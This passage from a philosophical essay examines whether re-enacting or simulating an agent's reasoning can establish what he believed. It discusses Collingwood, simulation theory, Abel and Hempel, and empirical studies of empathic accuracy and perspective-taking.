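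Collingwood thought that re-enactment could recover thoughts but not feelings or sensations, which pass and cannot return. We shall never know, he wrote, "how the flowers smelt in the garden of Epicurus". But someone who now follows Euclid's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal thinks what Euclid thought. Collingwood also claimed that she performs the same act of thinking. To the objection that there are two acts, centuries apart, he replied that someone who thinks about the angles for five seconds, lets his mind wander for three and then comes back to them has resumed one act, and that a change of thinker should make no more difference than a gap in time. This is hard to accept, but the method doesn't seem to depend on it. A historian who has reconstructed the emperor's reasons has what she needs, even if her thinking is a separate act with the same content.

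Collingwood also denied that re-enacting a thought is enough to show that the agent had it. He observed that politicians writing their memoirs remember a crisis vividly but credit themselves with ideas they reached only later. To be sure of what he thought twenty years ago, a man needs evidence, such as a letter he wrote then or something he is known to have said or done. Historians need the same sort of evidence for what other people thought.

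The emperor's view of his situation consists largely of his beliefs about it. In Collingwood's procedure, the historian has to envisage that view before she can begin to deliberate. She may then discover why an emperor who saw things that way chose one course over another, but she supplied his view herself at the start.

### Simulation, step by step

In 1986 two philosophers, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, independently revived the idea as an account of how people understand one another every day. It is now known as simulation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess player who wants to predict his opponent's next move. Spelled out, he does the following:

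1. He sets aside beliefs and aims of his own that she does not share, such as his knowledge that he has laid a trap.
2. He imagines having the beliefs and desires that he supposes she has, for example that his knight is undefended and that she wants to take it.
3. He lets his own decision-making run on these imagined states as it would on real ones.
4. He stops short of acting. The result is a pretend decision, and simulation theorists describe his decision-making as running "off-line".
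5. He attributes the decision to her.

Re-enactment can work only if imagined beliefs combine in much the same way as real ones, and to a large extent they do. Someone who imagines that Rome is in France, and knows that people in France speak French, will conclude in imagination that Romans speak French. It is less certain that the same mental mechanism handles both kinds of belief. There is good evidence that visual imagination reuses the mechanisms of sight. For example, some patients who fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. For belief, direct evidence is scarce, according to the encyclopedia. Simulation theorists argue mainly that a second mechanism is unlikely to have evolved when the first would do.

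Their rivals, the theory-theorists, think that people understand one another by applying a tacit theory of mind, much as most speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state. An observer with such a theory does not need to pretend anything. He takes the opponent's beliefs and desires as premises, adds a generalisation about what people with such beliefs and desires do, and derives her move. Much of cognitive science relies on explaining abilities by knowledge stored in the mind, so *Folk Psychology*, a reply to Gordon and to another simulation theorist, Alvin Goldman, treats the dispute as a test of that approach.

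Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is theorising in disguise. *Simulation Theory* recounts his example of imagining that he is a suspension bridge and wondering what he would do when the wind blows. What occurs to him will depend on how much he knows about bridges. This is true of bridges because Dennett has no bridge-like mechanism to run. But a chess player trying to predict a decision has a mechanism for making decisions, and he can use it without knowing how it works, just as someone can find out whether a joke is funny by listening to it.

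Still, people don't always simulate. An observer who knows that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can infer that Jimmy is happy. But if Jimmy knows that the dollar is his sister's and that she has been crying over it, the rule no longer holds. The observer probably realises this by imagining Jimmy's situation rather than by consulting a longer rule. People probably use both methods, and many researchers now defend mixed accounts. With either method, an observer who wants to predict an action has to start with some idea of what the agent believes.

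### Three versions of simulation

Goldman described the last step of the procedure in the most detail. In his account, the observer simulates the other person, notices by introspection what state this has produced in him, classifies it (as a decision to take the knight, for example), and then judges that the other person is in the same state. The observer must therefore be able to recognise his own mental states and have concepts such as belief and decision.

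Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, objects that this is essentially the old inference by analogy. He thinks the observer need not look inward. Suppose a timid man wants to understand why a reckless one is walking towards a bear. If he asks what he himself would do in that situation, he will answer that he would run. On Gordon's view, he can instead become the reckless man in imagination, as an actor becomes a character, so that "I" refers to the reckless man. Gordon claims that once the timid man has done this, he is already representing the reckless man's state of mind, without making any judgement about it.

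Critics reply that being in a state, even in imagination, is different from judging that someone else is in it. They have a point when an observer wants to say what the reckless man believes. The observer has not attributed any belief to the man until he judges that the man himself, and not only the character the observer has been playing, believes the bear is harmless.

Gordon and Goldman offer hypotheses about how the mind works, which experiments might refute. Heal instead argues that we can know without any experiment that simulation must play a substantial part in understanding other people. She also does not tie simulation to a particular mechanism. If one part of the brain dealt with real beliefs and another dealt with imagined ones by exactly the same logic, she would still count the second as simulating the first. A brain scan could therefore count against Goldman's version but not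 against hers.

### From the action back to the belief

In all these versions, simulation runs forwards, from beliefs and desires to a decision. An observer who has seen the action and wants to know the belief has to go the other way. Let *f* stand for his own decision-making, *b* for a set of beliefs, *d* for a set of desires and *a* for an action. Simulation gives him

*f*(*b*, *d*) = *a*.

The observer knows the agent's action, *a*, and wants to infer the belief behind it, *b*, but he can't run his own decision-making in reverse. He has to guess a combination of beliefs and desires, run his decision-making on it, and see whether it produces *a*. If it doesn't, he guesses again. Gordon described this in 1986 as "hypothetico-practical" inference. The observer tests a hypothesis as a scientist does, but instead of deducing its consequences, he acts on it in imagination and compares the result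 with what the agent did.

According to Gordon, the observer starts from his own view of the world and changes as little as he can, rather than trying every possible pair. Suppose he sees a man with a phone walk straight into a deep puddle. The observer would walk round the puddle if he included it in his own planning, so he removes it, and walking straight on then makes sense. In doing this he treats the man as ignorant of the puddle. Attributing a false belief takes an extra step. If a woman goes to where she left her treasure, and the observer knows that someone has moved it, he has to remove its real location from his planning and add the pretend fact that it is still where she left it.

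This method takes little effort and probably describes a good deal of everyday life. But the smallest change that makes sense of an action may not be the right one. The man may have seen the puddle and be wearing waterproof boots. Gordon accepts that the method suits small groups whose members see the world alike, and that understanding strangers from a very different culture would require extensive corrections. The test is also loose, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* notes, people who put themselves in someone's place usually find several actions unsurprising. The more actions a guess allows, the less support it gets when the agent performs one of them.

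Louis XIV's decision in 1688 shows how this works in a real case. That September he sent his army to besiege Philippsburg, on the Rhine, instead of using it to threaten the Dutch. A historian who wants to know what he believed begins by setting aside what she knows and he did not: that William would land in November and, with very little fighting in England, be king within months. Next she supposes, with Trevelyan, that Louis expected a landing to start a long civil war and wanted a free hand on the Continent. She then deliberates as if she were in his position. William's army will be stuck in England and unable to help the Germans, so it would be best to let him go and attack on the Rhine. This matches what Louis did, and she could attribute the belief to him and stop there. If she goes on to try other guesses, however, she gets the following results:

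| Supposed belief | Supposed desire | Decision in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| A landing will start a long civil war | A free hand on the Continent | Attack on the Rhine |
| William will not dare to sail this year | Quick gains in Germany | Attack on the Rhine |
| James II can defeat William unaided | To keep James on the throne cheaply | Attack on the Rhine |
| William will win quickly | Above all, to keep England out of his hands | Threaten the Dutch |

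Three of the four guesses lead to what Louis did. The last does not, so she can reject that combination but not the belief by itself, because Louis might have expected William to win quickly and cared more about the Rhine.

To get further, she needs evidence from outside the exercise. Louis's ambassador at The Hague had reported William's preparations, and early in September the ambassador warned the Dutch on Louis's behalf not to attack James. Louis would hardly have sent the warning if he had thought that no invasion was planned. But he may then have believed that the warning would work, in which case the second guess could still be right. Weber's imaginary experiment does not settle the matter either. If she imagines that Louis did not expect a civil war but was confident that William would stay at home, he still sends his army to the Rhine. A letter from that summer in which Louis told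 a confidant what he expected to happen in England would be much better evidence, though she would then have to ask why he wrote it.

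## Whether re-enactment can establish what someone believes

A historian can re-enact Louis XIV's reasoning in 1688 from at least three different beliefs and each time reach the decision to attack on the Rhine. Critics of *Verstehen* conclude that re-enactment suggests what an agent may have believed but gives no evidence that he believed it. Some defenders reply that it does give evidence under certain conditions. Others reply that nobody can explain an action by a reason without re-enactment. These replies need separate treatment, since re-enactment might be necessary for such explanations without being evidence of what the agent believed.

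### Abel's neighbour

The sociologist Theodore Abel made the best-known case for the critics in 1948. One of his examples was a day in April when the weather suddenly turned freezing. He saw his neighbour get up from his desk, go to the woodshed, chop some wood and carry it into the house. The neighbour lit a fire and went back to his writing. Abel concluded that the man had felt cold and wanted to get warm, though he had observed neither the feeling nor the wish. He thought he had supplied them in three steps:

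1. He "internalised" the stimulus, by imagining how a sudden drop in temperature would affect him. It would make him feel cold.
2. He internalised the response in the same way. Lighting a fire would make him warm.
3. He connected the two feelings by what he called a behaviour maxim, in this case that a person who feels cold will seek warmth.

People draw such maxims from their own experience and seldom state them, let alone test them. Abel thought the operation useful because it relieves our unease at unexpected behaviour and gives us hunches. But it shows only that a connection is possible. He wanted experiments and statistics to find out whether the connection is probable.

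Abel gives the example of farmers, fewer of whom marry in years when the crops fail. Most people find this easy to understand because a bad harvest makes a farmer anxious about money, marriage is a new commitment, and anxious people avoid new commitments. Abel argued that we accept the connection because the figures show it, and would accept it even if we could not understand it. He could have added that if marriages had gone up after bad harvests, we would have understood that too, since people in trouble want company and help with the work.

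Abel's three steps leave out much of what re-enactment involves. They get from one feeling to another by a rule of thumb, whereas Collingwood's historian weighs the emperor's reasons for and against an edict. The neighbour must also have thought that there was wood in the shed and that a fire would heat the room, and Abel attributed both beliefs to him without noticing. Still, Abel's conclusion doesn't depend on these details, and Collingwood himself granted that a historian needs evidence beyond the re-enactment.

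### The snake and the cup of coffee

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone comes to think of a hypothesis from what justifies accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene occurred to him when he dreamed of a snake biting its own tail, but the dream was not anyone's reason for accepting the structure.

In 1942 Hempel called empathy a heuristic device, meaning an aid to finding hypotheses, and denied that historians needed it even for that. A historian who cannot empathise with a paranoid ruler may still be able to explain his actions by the principles of abnormal psychology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Hempel's point, finding that she would have acted as he did does not entitle her to claim that anyone of that type or in that situation would. Otto Neurath, a sociologist and philosopher, compared understanding to a good cup of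 coffee, which helps a scholar work but is not part of her findings.

Hempel and Neurath were logical empiricists, who wanted scientists to test every claim by logic and observation. *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1972), an essay that borrowed Abel's title and took him as the model of this approach, observes that logical empiricists nearly always discussed *Verstehen* in order to play down its importance. Uebel (2010) warns in *Opposition to verstehen in orthodox logical empiricism* that their opposition was less clear-cut than people often suppose.

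Ernest Nagel, another critic, pointed out that anyone who explains an action by a state of mind is guessing both that the agent was in that state and that people in that state tend to act that way. Abel's maxims bear only on the second guess. Knowing that cold people seek warmth doesn't tell us whether the neighbour lit a fire because he was cold or because he expected a guest.

### Understanding without a method

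Alfred Schutz, a social theorist who built on Weber's work, thought these critics had misunderstood *Verstehen*. In *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences* (1954), he agreed with Nagel that an observer who tried to identify himself with the agent would produce only a private image that nobody else could check, but he knew of no social scientist of any stature who had recommended this. He argued that *Verstehen* is primarily the way ordinary people experience one another. We see at once that someone is posting a letter, as Weber's observer sees that a man is chopping wood. We learn to see actions this way as we grow up, without relying on introspection.

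His best argument is about scientists themselves. To check a colleague's results, a scientist has to know what the colleague observed, what he was trying to find out, and why he thought the observation mattered. She learns this by understanding him, much as she understands anyone who talks to her, and not by recording his movements, looking into her own mind or imagining that she is him. So a critic who distrusts this kind of understanding still relies on it when he demands findings that other scientists can check.

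This argument is convincing, but it shows only that we cannot do without understanding in general. Abel could have agreed and still asked how we know that a particular attribution is right, since the scientist may misread her colleague's notes.

Schutz claimed that other people can check our understanding at least as well as they can check what we see. When jurors discuss whether a defendant killed with "premeditated malice", they follow rules of evidence, and an appeal court may review the result. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that understanding must be private. Yet the jurors check one another mainly by pointing to evidence, such as the receipt for the gun. If they only compared their impressions of the defendant's state of mind, twelve people with the same prejudice would agree and might all be wrong.

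Schutz also pointed to successful prediction. Someone who posts a properly addressed letter in New York can be fairly confident that it will arrive in Chicago, because he understands what postal workers do. This example counts against inferring beliefs from successful prediction, since the letter arrives whatever any of the workers believes about it. A postman who is convinced that it contains a bomb threat, or that nobody writes letters any more, will still deliver it if he does his job. Schutz more or less accepted this. He thought that we grasp other people's unique motives only in special situations, and then only in fragments, and that otherwise we rely on types, such as the postman.

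Schutz held that social scientists refine these types into models. An economist might imagine a producer who has only the thoughts relevant to setting output, and compare what this "puppet" would do under free competition and in a cartel. Schutz required that if a real person acted as the model does, she and the people around her would find the action understandable in everyday terms. This requirement keeps the model connected to everyday life and seems right for economics. Such a model will not help the historian of 1688, who wants to know what Louis expected rather than what a typical king would have expected.

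### When a plausible story counts as evidence

Two other philosophers, Michael Scriven and Michael Martin, thought that re-enactment could do more than suggest hypotheses. Their claims are easier to assess if we first say what it would be for a successful re-enactment to support an attribution. Let *B* be the claim that the agent had a certain belief, and let *R* be the observer's finding that he can get from that belief to her action in imagination. By Bayes's theorem,

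P(*B* | *R*) / P(not-*B* | *R*) = [P(*R* | *B*) / P(*R* | not-*B*)] × [P(*B*) / P(not-*B*)].

The fraction in the first square brackets is how often re-enactment succeeds when the attribution is true, divided by how often it succeeds when the attribution is false. Suppose the observer is initially 50 per cent confident that the agent had the belief. If he can make sense of 95 per cent of true attributions and 80 per cent of false ones, success should raise his confidence to only 54 per cent. If the figures are 90 and 30, it should raise it to 75 per cent. In these terms, Abel's complaint is that the fraction is close to 1 because people can make sense of nearly anything.

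Martin thought that re-enactment could support a hypothesis as part of an argument from analogy. If the observer knows that he acted on a certain belief in a certain situation, and has grounds for thinking that the agent was in a similar situation and is like him in the respects that matter, he can conclude that she probably acted on the same belief. Martin suspected that the critics would accept this argument, and he was probably right, because the observer must still find out by ordinary means how alike he and the agent are. For example, a woman who has often faked a headache to leave dull parties has some reason to suspect her sister of doing the same when she leaves one early, citing a headache, but much less reason to suspect a stranger.

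Scriven relied on the observer's record. If someone's empathic insights have usually been correct, her next one deserves some trust, even if nobody can explain how she does it. Martin objected that the insight then verifies nothing by itself, since part of the support comes from her record. That is true, but it is also true of a thermometer. Nobody should trust one that has never agreed with any other, yet we usually accept thermometer readings as evidence of the temperature, not just as a source of hunches about it.

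It is hard to compile a record of how often someone is right about what other people believe. We need cases in which we have found out in some other way what those people believed. We can ask them, if we have reason to think they will be honest and know their own minds. Correctly predicting what they will do is not enough, as the case of the silent Muscovite showed. Even a good record may not apply to other kinds of people. A therapist's success in reading her patients, for example, is little evidence that she can tell what a seventeenth-century king believed.

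So Abel was wrong if he meant that a successful re-enactment can never count as evidence. It can count for a fair amount when the observer and the person observed are demonstrably alike, but how much it counts depends on facts that the observer cannot learn from the re-enactment.

### Stueber's argument from relevance

Karsten Stueber, writing in 2006, conceded a good deal to Hempel. He accepted that explanations by beliefs and desires are causal, that they rely implicitly on generalisations, and that to show an action was appropriate is not to show why the agent did it. But he denied that empathy matters only when we are looking for hypotheses. His argument, which develops ideas from Heal and Collingwood, runs roughly as follows:

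1. When we explain an action by a belief in the everyday way, we treat the belief as the agent's reason, and not merely as something inside her that set off the movement.
2. Whether a belief is a reason for an action depends on what else the agent believes and wants.
3. No theory lists which of her other beliefs and desires are relevant in a given situation.
4. People can nevertheless tell what is relevant by thinking the matter through for themselves.
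5. So to recognise a belief as someone else's reason, an observer has to re-enact her thinking.

The umbrella example shows why the third step is plausible. A belief that it will rain is a reason to take an umbrella, unless the woman is driving from one garage to another, it is too windy to hold one up, or she needs both hands for the baby. The belief may also give her less reason if the only umbrella in the house advertises the bank that has just sacked her. Nobody could finish this list, yet most of us see at once that each item matters. Philosophers call the general difficulty the frame problem, after an early problem in programming computers to track what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

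Stueber based this step on our persistent failure to solve the frame problem, which now supports it less well. Language models can discuss people's reasons for acting and usually pick out the considerations that matter without being given a list. He could answer that a model, like a human observer, uses a general ability to reason and has no theory of relevance. If so, his argument still holds, but "re-enactment" then includes processes that may have nothing to do with empathy.

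If the argument works, a historian needs her own sense of what matters in war and diplomacy to see how each belief she considered attributing to Louis could have been a reason to attack on the Rhine. But she can't tell from that sense which of those beliefs he held.

Re-enactment also does not settle exactly what a belief is about. If a medieval physician bled a feverish patient, a historian can suppose that he thought there was too much blood in the body, or that he thought the blood was out of proportion to the other three humours. Whichever belief she imagines holding, she will decide to bleed the patient. To find out which he held, she should read the medical books he learned from and see what he did for patients with other complaints. Re-enactment may help her follow the books, but in this case she needs what is written in them to tell the two beliefs apart.

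The agent may also fail to think of a relevant fact that she knows. The observer may notice that the wind is too strong for an umbrella, and infer from the woman's taking one that she hadn't heard the forecast of gales, when in fact she had heard it but didn't connect it with the umbrella. The better he is at seeing what matters, the more easily he may assume that other people have seen it too.

Stueber's argument, then, shows at most that re-enactment is indispensable, not that it is reliable. This is still more than Hempel allowed. If an observer has learned all he can about an agent and still cannot see how a belief could have counted in favour of her action, he has some reason to doubt that he has found her reason. So re-enactment can help test hypotheses as well as suggest them, mainly by ruling some out.

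### Knights and delusions

Winch used the medieval knight to raise a difficulty for the view that understanding people means thinking as they do. A modern reader's assumptions about honour, rank and God are very different from the knight's, so it is hard to see how she could think exactly as he did.

According to the chronicler Froissart, King John of Bohemia, who was blind, asked his knights at the battle of Crécy in 1346 to lead him far enough forward to strike a blow with his sword. They tied their horses' bridles together and rode into the fighting, where he died. A historian can easily suppose that John thought honour required this, but she will find it much harder to give that thought the weight he gave it. If she deliberates from it in her own way, she may well decide not to fight.

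Someone trying to re-enact a knight's thoughts has to learn about chivalry before imagining anything, and may have to correct the result afterwards, but this is no reason to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects replies which stress that the aim was never to become the other person, so an observer who remains himself has not failed. A Christian and an atheist may interpret a Buddhist's conduct differently, but they can compare their interpretations and argue about them. If the Buddhist is alive, she can tell them both that they are wrong. One reason to be more cautious about the knight is that he is dead and cannot correct his interpreters.

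Sometimes an observer cannot imagine the other person's reasons at all. The encyclopedia mentions school shooters, who may state their motives in manifestos without enabling anyone else to see how these could be reasons for murdering children. We can then rely only on generalisations, such as that isolated or depressed people sometimes do such things.

Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist who later became a philosopher, built a limit of this kind into the foundations of psychiatry. Gough (2023), in *Understanding understanding in psychiatry*, describes Jaspers's distinction between static understanding, which is grasping what a patient is experiencing, and genetic understanding, which is grasping how one mental state emerges from another. Jaspers thought it seems self-evident to us that a man who is attacked becomes angry and that a betrayed lover becomes jealous. He did not trust empathy alone even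 in such cases, and told psychiatrists to study patients' gestures, question patients directly and have them write accounts of themselves.

Jaspers thought that genetic understanding of delusions was impossible. People with Cotard delusion believe that they are dead, and people with Capgras delusion believe that a perfect impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their spouse. Jaspers held that however much a psychiatrist learns about such a patient's life, he will never see how the belief could have grown out of it, and that he should therefore leave its explanation to biologists.

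Gough thinks it a mistake to divide psychiatry in this way, though he welcomes the attempt to make empathy more rigorous. Later research on Capgras delusion supports him. In the 1990s psychologists found that these patients lack the usual bodily response to familiar faces, though they still recognise them. Knowing this, we can begin to imagine the situation of a patient whose wife comes in, looks exactly like his wife, and feels like a stranger. This biological finding makes his belief that she is an impostor a little easier to understand, though still not easy, because some people with brain damage lack the same response and never form such a belief about their relatives.

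Capgras delusion also suggests that re-enactment is not always needed to find out what someone believes. The patient tells the psychiatrist what he believes, long before the psychiatrist understands why he believes it. Some philosophers doubt that delusions are beliefs at all, partly because patients who say their wives have disappeared often make no effort to find them. But these philosophers base their doubt on how patients behave, not on how hard it is to imagine being such a patient.

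### Imagining a belief and imagining an experience

We can easily imagine believing that the earth is flat, and work out that we would then worry about the edge. Imagining an experience is harder, at least if we have never had one like it. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, seems unable to imagine what other people experience when they see a ripe tomato, though she can still know that they believe it is ripe. Some philosophers therefore distinguish agential empathy, in which we re-enact another person's beliefs and other attitudes, from experiential empathy, which is supposed to tell us what that person's experience is like.

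L. A. Paul has argued since 2014 that ordinary life is full of cases like Mary's. Someone without children, she claims, cannot know what it would be like for her to be a parent, and so cannot rationally decide to become one by imagining it. Her argument is about imagining one's own future, but if it is sound, a childless observer is at least as badly placed to imagine what being a parent is like for somebody else. Others think that people can partly work out what it is like by listening to parents and combining experiences of their own.

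Even if Paul is right, an observer can still attribute beliefs to parents. A man without children can know that a mother believes her son is upstairs. But he may go wrong when he infers her beliefs from what she does. Suppose she runs into a burning house to fetch the boy, up a staircase that is about to collapse. The man asks himself what he would have to believe to do the same. He would have to believe the stairs were safe, so he attributes that belief to her. In fact she thought they would probably give way. Because he underestimated how much she wanted to reach her son, he explained her action by a belief she didn't have.

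Imagining someone's feelings also depends on imagining her beliefs. To share a friend's outrage at a guest, we have to suppose, as she does, that he was rude to her, which requires knowing what she counts as rude. The two kinds of imagining are distinct, but an observer who can imagine only beliefs will misread some actions, and one who attends only to feelings will not know what those feelings are about.

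Peter Goldie objected to taking another person's perspective by trying to imagine being her, with her character and way of thinking, even when the observer has had the right experiences. He did not object to imagining what we would do in her place. A generous woman gives money to a beggar without thinking about her generosity. A stingy man who tries to imagine being her has to keep reminding himself to be generous, which makes his deliberation very different from hers. The problem is worse when she is torn between two options, because he has to resolve the conflict himself and so substitutes his decision for hers.

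Goldie's objection is persuasive about hard choices and about people very unlike ourselves, but weaker where character hardly matters. If the woman is checking whether her train leaves at six or at seven, a stingy man can follow her reasoning as well as anyone. Many of the beliefs that explain what people do are this ordinary. Goldie allowed that the method might work in simple cases, between people who are alike and thinking clearly.

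### Quine's linguist

W. V. Quine wrote in 1990 that empathy "dominates the learning of language", in a passage quoted in Elkatip's *Synthesising Intersubjectively* (1997). He wrote this although he insisted that we learn language by observing what people say and do in situations we share with them, and that its meaning contains nothing beyond what we could learn in this way. He had in mind both a child learning its first language and a linguist translating a language that no outsider has studied. When a child says "cat", its mother considers whether the cat is visible from where the child is sitting before encouraging the child. The linguist likewise imagines standing where the speaker stands and asks what there would have prompted him to speak.

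According to *Linguaggio ed empatia in W.V. Quine* (2016), Quine worked out his account of empathy only in his last years and often contrasted it, if only implicitly, with the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should attribute mostly true and coherent beliefs. For example, a villager sees a wooden rabbit decoy from the front and says "gavagai", while a linguist standing behind it can see that it is made of wood. If the linguist assumed that the villager had said something true, he would translate the word as "decoy". If he instead imagined what the villager sees, he would translate it as "rabbit" and conclude that the villager had made a mistake.

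Elkatip complains that Quine relies on empathy here for what he had officially assigned to sensory stimulation and people's responses to it, and that he never explained what empathy was. Baghramian (2016), in *Quine, Naturalised Meaning and Empathy*, argues that once empathy goes beyond automatic mirroring it involves norms, which do not fit easily into Quine's scientific picture of language. The decoy illustrates her worry. When the linguist asks what he would say if he stood in front of the decoy, he is partly asking what it would be reasonable to think from there, and he cannot learn that from a description of the villager's behaviour.

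Quine held that empathy guides the linguist even in guessing at grammar and the meanings of single words, but he did not think empathy made any of these guesses correct. If another linguist with equal empathy for the villagers produced a rival translation, Abel would have looked for a further test to decide between them, whereas Quine thought the choice might be indeterminate.

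## How accurate people are at reading other minds

Scriven thought that a good record could entitle us to trust someone's empathic insights. To compile such a record, we need to know what the people she observed were really thinking. In 1990 the psychologist William Ickes and three colleagues published a method for finding out:

1. Researchers film a person, the target, in conversation.
2. The target watches the recording and writes down what she was thinking or feeling at particular moments. In some studies she stops it whenever she remembers having had a thought, and in others the researchers stop it at fixed intervals.
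3. A perceiver, who may be the other person in the conversation or a stranger, watches the same recording. At the same moments, he writes down what he thinks was on her mind.
4. Judges compare the two sets of notes and award points for similarity. The perceiver's score is his share of the points available.

This measures what Ickes called "empathic accuracy". The name is misleading, because the perceiver need not sympathise with the target or imagine being her. He may use any method, so his score doesn't show which one he used.

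### Guessing a passing thought

Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, gave 197 students sixteen short excerpts from conversations in which pairs of people argued about influential films. At the end of one excerpt, the person whose thoughts the students had to guess had written "BORED!". A student who answered that the person was uninterested, bored and uncomfortable received the full two points. One who wrote "calm, just listening" received one point, and one who thought the person was fairly interested received none. The students averaged 6.87 points out of 32, or 21 per cent. Because partly correct answers earned a point, someone could score 20 per cent by half guessing two thoughts in five and missing the rest, so the average is not the share of thoughts the students guessed correctly.

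People who live together can score just as low. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (2016), Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues asked 155 couples, together for twelve years on average, to discuss something they disagreed about for eleven minutes. The partners averaged about 20 per cent for inferring each other's thoughts and 21 per cent for feelings. Strangers can do much worse. The 326 White American students in Hodges and Kezer's *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (2021) averaged 9 per cent when shown interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East.

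Couples may still know each other better than strangers do, despite these figures, because the studies used different conversations and scoring scales, and a person in the middle of an argument may be hard to read. It is safer to compare perceivers within one study. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes one experiment in which male friends read each other's thoughts better than male strangers did, and another in which dating partners did better than friends. Ickes puts average accuracy at roughly 20 per cent for strangers and 35 per cent for close friends and spouses. Martin had argued that an observer can rely on re-enactment when he resembles the agent, but the male friends did better because of what they already knew about each other, not because they had similar personalities.

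Perceivers learn most from what the target says. Hall and Schmid Mast gave some students the full video, some only the sound, some a transcript and some the video without sound. Words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone of voice and then by what the students could see, so an observer who sees only a silent action lacks the most useful information. Hodges and Kezer found that students scored higher when their guesses stayed close to what the target was saying. Students also scored higher when their guesses fitted common stereotypes of Middle Eastern men. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the stereotypes to be hostile and wrong, but many were neutral or even flattering. A perceiver can therefore raise their score by repeating what the target has just said, or by writing down what people like him usually think, without re-enacting his thoughts.

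Scriven's argument also depends on some people being reliably better at this than others, and there is little evidence that they are. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, report that researchers have found few traits that reliably correlate with high scores. They suspect that some apparent differences in ability reflect how much the perceiver knows or cares about a certain kind of target. Effort and practice seem to help. Klein and Hodges, in *Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy*, found that both men and women did better when paid for accuracy. In *Learning to Read Minds*, an experiment with 195 adults, those who learned after each guess what the target had actually been thinking improved more than those who only practised.

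All these averages are rough. *A scoping review of empathic accuracy*, which covers 172 studies published up to September 2022, found that researchers used very different procedures and rarely registered their plans in advance.

### Taking a perspective and asking for it

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether trying harder to see things from another person's point of view helps people understand that person better. The researchers first described some of the tests to 336 people, about two thirds of whom predicted that perspective-taking would improve accuracy.

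In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers from photographs or short videos, for example deciding which emotion a face showed or whether someone was lying. Those told to take the other person's perspective took longer and did slightly worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the next nine, most participants predicted the tastes or opinions of a partner or of someone they had just met. Perspective-taking again did not help overall, though its effect varied in direction between experiments. In one, people told to take their partner's perspective predicted 6.0 of 21 opinions exactly, on average, against 4.9 for those without the instruction. In a very similar experiment, the averages were 4.0 with the instruction and 4.6 without it.

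In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with twenty statements. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, while others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number the predictor expected to have right |
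|---|---|---|
| Whatever seemed best | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Random guessing would have given about 2.8, according to The World (2015), a radio programme that reported on the research. Imagining the partner's day probably made predictions somewhat less accurate. The drop from 4.90 to 3.95 could be due to chance, but these predictors' answers were also further from their partners' on average, a statistically significant difference.

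Asking worked, unsurprisingly, since the predictors had heard their partners discuss the same statements minutes earlier. More worryingly, every group expected to have far more right than it did, and people who were more confident were hardly more accurate. An observer who is completely convinced by his re-enactment of someone's thoughts therefore has little more reason to trust it than if he had doubts.

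Perspective-taking may have failed to help because it replaces one source of information with another that is no better. Married people tend to agree with each other, and in a 1987 study that Eyal and colleagues cite, spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own. Gordon's observer, who starts from his own view of the world and adjusts it as little as he can, would have done well there.

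These experiments do not show that re-enactment is useless, because they mostly compare some perspective-taking with a little more. In the eight that used a seven-point scale to measure effort to adopt the other person's perspective, people without the instruction rated their effort at between 4.1 and 5.4, compared with 5.4 to 5.9 for those who had received it. Hardly any of the tasks involved inferring someone's beliefs from their behaviour.

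### Knowing too much

An observer often knows things that the agent does not. In an experiment published in 2003 by Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr, each participant hid a roll of tape in a paper bag. The participant then moved objects around a set of shelves on the instructions of someone who, as the participant knew, did not know what was in the bag. When this person asked for "the tape", she could only have meant a cassette tape that both of them could see. Most participants nevertheless tried to move the bag at least once. If asked, they could surely have said that she did not know what was in it, but they failed to use this knowledge when interpreting her words. Ian Apperly and colleagues found similar mistakes with a related task in 2010. Some psychologists have since argued that such tasks test attention more than the understanding of other minds.

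Susan Birch and Paul Bloom studied beliefs more directly in 2007. In their scenario, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister moves it to a red one, then rearranges the containers so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container 34 per cent on average, while those who knew only that her sister had moved the violin gave it 23 per cent. Knowing the violin's location made no clear difference when it had been moved to a container that Vicki had no particular reason to try. People seem to let their own knowledge influence their estimates mainly when they can find another way to justify the answer. The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt found a much weaker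 one in 2014 with far more participants.

Eyal and colleagues used a version of the violin story in four experiments. Participants given no special instruction gave the red container a probability of 21 to 39 per cent, and telling people to adopt Vicki's perspective lowered this by 4 to 11 percentage points. Perspective-taking helped here because the researchers had chosen a case where participants' own knowledge was bound to mislead them. But since all the participants knew where the violin was, we cannot tell how much of the 21 to 39 per cent was due to that knowledge.

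Similarly, a historian of 1688 who knows that William won within months may find it harder than she should to believe that Louis expected a long war, even after telling herself to forget the outcome.

### The argument from error

Saxe accepts in *Against simulation* (2005) that simulation can explain this sort of mistake, because an observer who forgets to set aside something he knows will start his simulation from the wrong beliefs. But Saxe argues that other mistakes show that people rely on a theory of how minds work. Stich and Nichols had made the same argument earlier in *Second Thoughts on Simulation* (1995).

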